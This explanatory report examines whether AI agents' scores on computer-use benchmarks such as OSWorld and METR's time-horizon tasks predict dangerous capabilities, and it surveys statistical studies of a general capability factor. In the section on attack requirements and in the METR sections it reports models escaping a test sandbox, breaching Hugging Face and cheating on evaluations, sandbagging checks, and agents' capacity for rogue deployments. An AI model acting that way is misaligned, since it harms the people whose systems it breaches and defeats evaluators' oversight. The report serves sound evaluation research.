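# Whether general computer-use skill predicts dangerous capabilities in AI agents

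## What is tested and what link is claimed

An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and can take many steps towards a goal. Developers and outside researchers test agents in two largely separate ways. Computer-use tests consist of ordinary office and technical tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, filing an expense claim or installing a program. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure abilities that could enable severe harm, mainly in cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself to new machines and continuing to run there) and automated AI research. It is an open question whether agents' results on the first kind of test predict their results on the second.

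Ordinary computer tasks are safe to test because an agent that makes a mistake in a spreadsheet inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running within a real one, harms nobody. A short program can also grade the result. Dangerous abilities are harder to measure because specialists have to write the tasks and often judge the answers, publication can give attackers useful material, and the test itself can create a hazard. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, describes an internal test on recent software flaws in which the model found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI then had to disclose them to the software's maintainers. It placed Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. If scores on harmless office tasks gave adequate warning of such an advance, developers and governments could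 monitor those scores instead of running more expensive tests of dangerous abilities.

### Two senses of computer use

Computer use in the narrow sense means operating a graphical desktop or browser by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The broad sense covers any multi-step task on a computer, including work through a command line or code. Much hacking happens at a command line, so the broad skill seems at first glance more closely related to hacking than the narrow one.

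The same model can score very differently under the two senses. MacAgentBench has 676 tasks in Apple's macOS. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them inside OpenClaw, a program that gave it a command line, scripting and a library of ready-made recipes. With only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it solved 39.2%, fewer than GPT-5.4's 58.4%. Much of OpenClaw's advantage came from the recipes. Claude with OpenClaw solved 89.4% of the tasks that had a suitable recipe, but on the other tasks most models scored lower with OpenClaw than without it. A high score in the broad sense can therefore partly reflect instructions that someone wrote for the agent beforehand.

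### OSWorld, followed through one task

The best-known computer-use benchmark is OSWorld, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it with 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, using common programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Each task has an instruction, a set-up file and a checking script.

In one of the simplest tasks, the set-up file starts a virtual machine and opens a spreadsheet at 260% zoom. An imaginary user complains that the cells are too big to click on and wants to zoom out a little. The agent receives this text and a view of the screen, usually a screenshot. It responds with a line of Python code that moves the mouse, clicks at a pair of coordinates or presses a key. The machine carries out the action and returns a new view. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished, declares it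 impossible (30 of the original tasks are impossible by design) or runs out of steps. A script then checks the zoom level, and the agent passes if it has gone down.

Nobody has to judge the result, and any route to the right end state counts. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out in a review of the benchmark that an agent can click the wrong spot on the zoom bar, shrink the sheet to a useless 10%, and still pass.

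Epoch AI's reviewers went through every task in a later version, and their findings bear directly on what an OSWorld score can predict:

- About 15% of tasks need only a terminal, and in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts.
- About 10% have serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a check that is too strict or too lax.
- About 10% depend on live websites, so their difficulty drifts as the sites change.
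- Many instructions are ambiguous enough that guessing the user's intention is the hardest part.

Most of the tasks are also short, taking fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands. Only 5% take more than 50. OSWorld therefore measures both narrow and broad computer use on short tasks, plus some skill at interpreting vague requests. A model can gain several points by improving at Python without improving at using a screen.

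### OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a repaired version of the benchmark, which the lab released in July 2025. About ten people worked through some 300 reported problems, including websites that blocked automated visitors, pages whose layout had changed, and scripts that failed correct answers. Where they could, they changed the checking script rather than the task. The lab also began running agents itself on a common platform so that scores would be comparable. Epoch AI found that about another 10% of the instructions had changed since that release, so scores from 2024 and 2026 come from somewhat different tests.

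In the original study, the best model solved 12.24% of tasks and people solved 72.36%. By August 2026, the leading models had passed the human figure. Yutori, a company that builds computer-use agents, keeps a copy of the official results, the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. An agentic framework, meaning a program built around one or more models, reached 90.2%. Anthropic reports 85.0% for Fable 5, according to a table of developers' scores compiled by R&D World (2026).

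"Above human level" here means above the 72% scored by computer science students who had basic software skills but had not used these particular programs. Their median time per task was under two minutes, and a skilled office worker might well score higher. XLANG Lab kept 72% as the human baseline for the repaired benchmark, although some of the faults it repaired may have lowered the students' score too.

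Scores are also lower when intermediate steps are graded. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge each one, with their judgments checked against human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is the lab's much harder successor to OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the original. In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading a policy guide, matching receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and finding missing employee details in an old report. It also has to notice a new email that changes the job halfway through. Scripts grade each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. The binary score is the share of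 tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints met, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the paper's experiments, with a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%.

Agents there usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they lacked clicking or coding skill. They also relied on different kinds of computer use. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, file and API operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between those and the graphical screen. A test this long is also expensive to run. The Opus 4.8 run cost about $72 a task, or nearly $8,000 for the set.

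Scores have since risen. OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the subset of tasks that works without internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which mixes official results with developers' own, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% as of early September. That figure may not be comparable because, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's published evaluation of Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. Epoch AI charts the binary score instead, which is a better measure of whether agents finish the job.

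Seven models appear on both of Yutori's lists:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified (success rate) | OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% | 47.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% |

The same models lead on both tests, but the rankings differ lower down. The bottom four score within about three points of each other on OSWorld-Verified, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of them there, scores nearly twice as high as the other three on the longer tasks. Settings differ between the runs, so the details deserve little weight. Still, performance on short computer tasks does not consistently predict performance on long ones, even when the tasks involve nothing dangerous.

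### How evaluators test dangerous capabilities

Cyber evaluations look most like computer-use tests. ExploitBench gives a model known software vulnerabilities and measures whether it can write code that successfully exploits them. OpenAI ran it with the production safeguards off because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

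A well-known biological example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A model can answer its questions without operating a computer. For autonomous replication, the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, which splits the task into obtaining money and computing power, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. RE-Bench tests AI research skill by comparing agents with human experts on open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering.

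These tests stand at different distances from the desktop. Exploit writing, replication and AI research all involve code and long chains of actions, and one would expect them to move with broad computer use. Virology questions depend far more on specialist knowledge. A single yes or no for "dangerous capabilities" may therefore be the wrong kind of answer. (Benchmarks that set openly harmful tasks on an ordinary desktop are another matter again, because their scores mix skill with willingness.)

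### Time horizon, elicitation and saturation

The most widely used measure of how far agents have come is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an independent evaluator, works it out. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and, for most of them, averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to human time. In its usual form the curve is

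P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster. It also does not mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks in that region it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was erratic on the rest.

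METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and include RE-Bench, so any correlation between time horizon and hacking or AI-research ability partly follows from the choice of tasks. The time people take also predicts difficulty for agents less well on desktop tasks. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments, only about 11% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were also easy for agents, partly because agents working from occasional screenshots have trouble with moving windows and with checking visual results.

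Every such score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. METR tries several set-ups on a small group of practice tasks before it runs the real test. In the OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori reproduces, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. If testers put more effort into elicitation on the dangerous-capability test than on the ordinary one, or vice versa, the relation between the two scores will partly reflect that difference in effort.

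A test is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OSWorld-Verified is close to that point. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are less than two points apart in R&D World's table, and roughly a tenth of the test's tasks contain serious errors, so it is unclear how much real room is left above 90%. Dangerous-capability tests saturate as well. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI also reported results on a new version built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months, partly because it was concerned that models had seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. METR's task suite had a ceiling too, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A saturated test is of little use as a predictor or as the outcome being predicted, because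 the models of most interest all score near the maximum.

### The claim in three parts

The idea that ordinary computer skill predicts dangerous capability bundles together three claims, and each could fail while the others held.

**Simple agency tasks measure one dimension.** According to this claim, results on spreadsheets, web forms and server repairs mostly reflect a single underlying ability, which statisticians call a general factor. If they instead reflect several loosely related skills, such as reading a screen, writing code and keeping track of a long job, then "general computer-use skill" is an average, and what it predicts will depend on which tests are included.

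**Dangerous capabilities lie on that dimension.** Under this claim, a model's level on ordinary tasks also roughly determines how well it can write exploits, replicate itself, do AI research or help with a pathogen. The claim could hold for some of these and fail for others. For instance, a developer that removed virology papers from its training data might weaken a model's biological knowledge without affecting its office skills.

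**The relation is stable enough to forecast with.** Two abilities can rise together for years simply because each new generation of models is better at most things. To support a forecast, a dangerous ability must also keep appearing at roughly the same general computer-use score when developers change their training methods, tools or priorities, and models must reach that score early enough for someone to act on it.

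## The argument from what an attack requires

One argument for linking ordinary computer skill to danger rests on what an attack requires, not on benchmark statistics. An AI agent that carries out an attack alone has to do a long job on a computer, which involves planning, operating tools, noticing when a step has failed and trying something else. An agent that cannot do these things to repair a server presumably cannot do them to break into one. If so, an agent would need general agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without help, before it could carry out an attack autonomously.

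An intrusion in July 2026 illustrates the steps an attack can involve. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved from system to system and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. An agent that gave up at the first error message would not have got that far, however much it knew about software flaws.

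*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early set of tests based on this reasoning. The researchers, at METR (formerly ARC Evals), wanted to know whether agents could replicate on their own and adapt when a strategy failed. They chose 12 tasks that they judged easier than replicating and adapting, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a consenting student's login details with a phishing email. An agent that could replicate in the real world should pass most or all of these tasks, so an agent that failed them probably could not replicate.

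The four agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, on GPT-4 and Claude, completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the target and put the results into the email. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication, but warned that the results set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because further training, better prompts or custom tools could turn the same model into a better agent. The argument is about the strongest agent anyone could build from a model, and testers see only the agents they have built themselves.

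### Necessary, sufficient or correlated

General agency is *necessary* for a dangerous ability if no model can have the ability without general agency. It is *sufficient* if every model with general agency also has the dangerous ability. The two are merely *correlated* if they tend to occur together, perhaps because larger training runs improve both, but either can occur alone.

The argument from what an attack requires supports only the claim that general agency is necessary, and only for attacks that the agent carries out by itself. If the argument is right, a model without general agency cannot mount such an attack, but a model with it may still lack other skills the attack needs. Many competent office workers can manage a complicated project but could not write a browser exploit. A necessary condition is useful because it depends on what the attack involves, so it should still hold after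 changes in training that would break a correlation.

The argument depends on which general skill the test measures, though. If an agent scores low on a graphical test because it reads screens poorly, the score does little to rule out dangerous capabilities, since the agent may still be good at using a command line. The argument works best with tests of broad computer use in which the agent has the tools an attacker would give it.

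A toy calculation shows how little a high general score can imply. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the agent gets both the general work and the specialist work right, with independent probabilities *g* and *s*:

P(success) = g × s

With general agency at 0.9 and specialist skill at 0.1, the agent succeeds 9% of the time. Perfecting its general agency raises that only to 10%. With agency at 0.1 and specialist skill at 0.9, the agent also succeeds 9% of the time, but raising agency to 0.9 increases that to 81%. An evaluator cannot tell from the general score alone which situation a model is in.

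General agency does set a ceiling on the success rate, because *s* cannot exceed 1 and so the product cannot exceed *g*. A model with general agency of 0.05 succeeds in at most one attempt in twenty, whatever it knows about exploits, whereas a ceiling of 0.9 is hardly a constraint. Real skills are harder to separate (recovering from a failed exploit takes both kinds), but low general agency would still limit success far more than high general agency if the exact formula were different.

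### METR's 2024 protocol

In 2024, METR turned the argument into an example protocol. A developer runs a model on mostly routine tasks of increasing length and combines the results into one score. The developer then uses the score to decide whether it can safely hold the model's weights, use the model internally, release it or train a stronger version. METR wanted a small team to be able to do all this in about a month for a few million dollars.

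The tasks fall into seven levels. A task at level *n* takes a person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes:

| Level | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research or coding question |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper |
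| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate transactions in payment data across currencies and time zones |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Find a network vulnerability, write a worm to exploit it and build a botnet |

Evaluators average the model's success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get a total, L. They then convert L into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's worked examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4 and fails all tasks at higher levels. This gives an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. Each increase of 1 in L multiplies the horizon by four. METR now calculates time horizons with a logistic curve instead, so hours on the two scales are not exactly equivalent.

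METR proposed one firm threshold, an H of one hour. Below it, METR thought it unlikely that any of the developer's decisions would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even a decision to train a successor with up to four times the effective computing power. H equals one hour when L is about 2.95. A model that did every task of up to an hour perfectly and failed all longer ones would score L = 3, which gives an H of 64 minutes, just above the threshold.

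Reliability matters here because METR expected an agent to need to complete dozens of routine tasks in a row to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at each of 24 steps 90% of the time completes all of them only 8% of the time, if it cannot repair its mistakes. At 99% per step, it completes them all 79% of the time. Low reliability is much less reassuring when an attacker needs only one success and can tolerate failures. A 10% chance of success per attempt gives a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. METR acknowledged that its tasks mostly left out goals where one success in many attempts is enough, and suggested giving agents about ten times the budget if evaluators added them.

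METR acknowledged that nobody had verified by experiment that the score matched models' dangerous capabilities. Beyond the one-hour line, it had no overall mapping from scores to danger that it felt able to defend, and it thought human working time was a poor measure of both difficulty for models and risk. The line was a cautious expert judgment. It also rested on an expectation that the first dangerous autonomous models would be fairly general, at least across language-based computer tasks. METR noted that the protocol would miss, for example, a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but not very good with computers.

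### From one hour to twenty

When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, the model's time horizon was more than two hours, so METR could no longer cite a horizon of under an hour and needed additional evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains and defends the resources to run independently of humans.

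In a November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The pessimistic end of its six-month projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR adopted 20 hours as a safe upper limit, assuming no sudden break in the trend.

METR then argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of its danger thresholds. For AI research, the threshold was speeding up researchers' work more than tenfold. Reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require close to full automation of engineering with minimal oversight, and agents that still failed more than a fifth of day-long tasks would not be reliable enough. For rogue replication,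 an agent would have to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR also drew on experience outside the benchmarks, where agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

In under two years, METR raised the horizon it would call low-risk from one hour to twenty. It did so because the 2024 threshold was deliberately very conservative, and by 2025 it had seen what more capable models did in practice. But nobody had observed replication become possible at a particular horizon, so both thresholds rest on judgments about how hard the attacks are.

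In 2026 the measurements became much less useful. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

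An argument from inability also needs tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR's measurements therefore no longer show that the leading models fall below even the twenty-hour line. No frontier model now has a low horizon, though a low horizon can still be good evidence about a small or old model, since a model that usually fails to repair a server is unlikely to keep copies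 of itself running against opposition.

### What replaced the horizon argument

Evaluators have begun to study the feared outcomes more directly. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and asked whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on the company's internal data. According to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV, the assessment found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training.

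Those two findings expose a weakness in how developers had used the argument. AI can speed researchers up considerably without full autonomy, though it may need full autonomy to replace them. METR (2026) had made this objection in May to Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had not considered that AI might substantially accelerate research without fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

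The situation is similar for agents that act without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Since the agents could plausibly start a small deployment, any reassurance about that risk has to come from evidence that they would not try or that monitoring would stop them.

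### Threats that need no autonomy

METR's 2024 protocol explicitly excluded harms in which the model does not have to act alone. Its examples included advice that helps more people create an engineered pandemic, superhuman skill in a narrow science that leads to a new weapon, and convincing deepfakes. In such cases a person can supply the planning and persistence that the model lacks. In the toy calculation, *g* then belongs to the person and the model together, so a low score for the model alone does not cap what they can do together.

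CSIS compares the requirements for an attack to the rungs of a ladder. A criminal, a laboratory or a state already has some of them, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI adds some of the missing ones. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, where the main obstacle was physical, AI from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. An agent's skill with spreadsheets would not have predicted either result.

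The argument therefore covers the main threats unevenly:

| Threat | Who does most of the steps | What low general agency rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | The agent | The threat itself |
| Cyberattack by an agent alone | The agent | Long attacks; less so cheap, repeated attempts |
| Cyberattack by a person with AI help | The person | Very little |
| Automated AI research | Agents, with or without staff | Full automation, but not a large speed-up |
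| Biological weapon made with AI advice | The person | Nothing |

METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk on replication and research automation and did not assess biological risks. OpenAI treated the same model as "High" capability in biology and released it with the corresponding safeguards. These judgments are compatible because they concern different routes to harm.

### Why failure is better evidence than success

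Ordinary tasks are easier than attacks in several ways. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), objects that METR's tasks involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes. A real network has defenders, and one mistake can alert them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents achieve in real research work. If these critics are right, passing the tests is weak evidence that a model could carry out an attack. Failing them would still be evidence that it could not, because an agent that fails at easier tasks is even less likely to succeed at an attack.

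However, the failure has to reflect a lack of ability. In the 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues had human overseers rewrite the agents' refusals to measure ability rather than willingness. Faulty tasks can also make an agent fail at things it can do. When METR removed seven problematic tasks from its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could lower results even more.

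A failed test of general agency is strong evidence that a model can't carry out an attack only if capable models rarely fail the test. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that one model in ten could carry out a certain attack, that these capable models fail the test 2% of the time because of faults in the testing, and that incapable models fail it 60% of the time. A failed test then lowers the probability that a model is capable from 10% to about 0.4%, while a pass raises it to only about 21%. But if poor elicitation makes capable models fail 30% of the time, a failed test lowers the probability to only about 5%.

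## Statistical studies of a single capability dimension

The argument from what an attack requires treats general agency as a single quantity. Benchmark scores can be used to check this. Researchers have collected the scores of dozens, sometimes thousands, of models on many tests and calculated how many separate dimensions are needed to reproduce them. They nearly always find one large dimension, meaning that models that score well on one test tend to score well on almost all the others. The cause of this pattern is much less clear, and few of the studies include a test in which a model operates a computer.

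### How principal component analysis works

The commonest tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and it looks for weighted sums of the columns that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Here is a toy example with invented scores:

| Model | Spreadsheet tasks | Server repairs | First component | Second component |
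|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | −1.9 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 0 | −0.6 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 0 | +0.6 |
| D | 80% | 70% | +1.9 | 0 |

The analyst puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j*, a component gives the model a single score

Gᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₖzᵢₖ

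where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The first component has the weights that make G vary as much as possible from model to model. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

In the toy table, the two tests correlate at 0.8. The first component weights them equally and accounts for 90% of the variance. The difference between them is the second component, which accounts for the other 10%. Models B and C get the same score on the first component, although B is clearly better at repairing servers and C at spreadsheets. Someone worried about what an agent might do to a server would therefore want to know its score on the second component too.

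Factor analysis is similar to PCA. It assumes that each score depends partly on factors that several tests share and partly on something unique to the test, and it splits only the shared part into factors. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its score depends on that factor. A dominant factor on which all the tests load is called a general factor. Many researchers use parallel analysis to decide how many factors or components to keep. They generate random tables of the same shape as the real data and keep only the components that are larger than nearly all of those produced by chance.

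### One large component can have several causes

Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. When *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair among four tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.7) / 4, or about 78%, of the variance in standardized scores. The other three components explain 7.5% each. The formula uses only the number of tests and the correlation, so the result is the same whatever made the scores correlate.

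One possible cause is a single ability that accounts for 70% of the variance in every test, with luck and peculiarities of the test accounting for the rest. But unrelated abilities can produce the same correlations. Suppose half the models are old and half are new, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated within each generation. If the new models beat the old ones on every test by about three standard deviations (measured within a generation), the four tests still correlate at 0.7 in the combined table, and an analyst would find a general factor that reflects only the models' release dates.

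*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether a single general ability explains correlations between test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence was the cause. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the correlations would also arise if each test drew on a sample of many small processes and the samples overlapped. For example, if four tests each use ten unrelated skills of equal importance, and seven of those skills are common to all four, the correlation between any two of the tests is 0.7. In that case the general factor is a convenient summary of many skills, and a new test may not draw on the same ones.

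### Item response theory

PCA needs a full table, and benchmark tables are mostly empty because nobody runs every model on every test. Item response theory (IRT) works even with missing scores. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and it estimates the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together.

Epoch AI uses IRT for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single scale of general capability, which it builds from scores on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

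expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases relative to difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models and benchmarks relative to those two.

A benchmark with a steep slope separates models very well near its own difficulty but barely separates models far from it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

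This version of IRT allows each model only one ability, so it cannot detect a second. An analyst can only check how far the real scores differ from the predicted ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that the single number predicted most scores well but that some models were specialists, and they acknowledged that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI adds in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low index score while being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to find software flaws is such a specialist, so a general score would understate its ability to find them.

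### From question-answering tests to agents

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) was an influential early analysis. It covered 77 open base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks tested areas such as general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and writing short programs. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component increased linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

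None of the eight benchmarks involved operating a computer. Ruan and colleagues considered agents only when they used the components to forecast scores on two collections of agent tasks, and programming skill contributed most to that forecast. Their 80% figure therefore describes how models differed on exam-like questions, at a time when most models could barely act as agents.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a PCA on newer data that did include desktop tests. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The largest weights were for a test of graduate-level science questions (0.30), a coding test (0.29) and a mock mathematics olympiad (0.28). OSWorld was not among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights, so its weight was about 0.19 or less.

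The second component was only on the borderline of what parallel analysis would accept, but the computer-use tests were prominent in it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
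| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A high score on this component means that a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Desktop tests fall on the opposite side of this component from vision tests, which is odd because agents usually work from screenshots in desktop tests. Perhaps the scores depended more on getting through a long task than on seeing the screen clearly.

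OSWorld scores may still follow the first component fairly closely, since it is much larger than the second. But two models with equal general scores could differ noticeably in computer use depending on who made them. A forecaster who used the general score to estimate agentic skill would have underrated Claude models and overrated GPT models.

### Larger tables in 2026

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, put together 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them with different numbers of dimensions. Two dimensions worked best. All 133 benchmarks, including those for agentic tasks and tool use, loaded on the first dimension in the same direction and with broadly similar strength. The second separated subjects, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics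 and web research at the other. (CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, fell at the mathematics and web-research end, away from coding.)

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, mostly tests of reasoning and knowledge, to predict its other scores with a median error of about 4 percentage points. They also tried predicting each score without any others from the same category, such as a mathematics score without other mathematics scores, and found no detectable loss of accuracy. This is some of the best statistical evidence that scores in one field help predict scores in another.

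A smaller analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) produced a similar result. Across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

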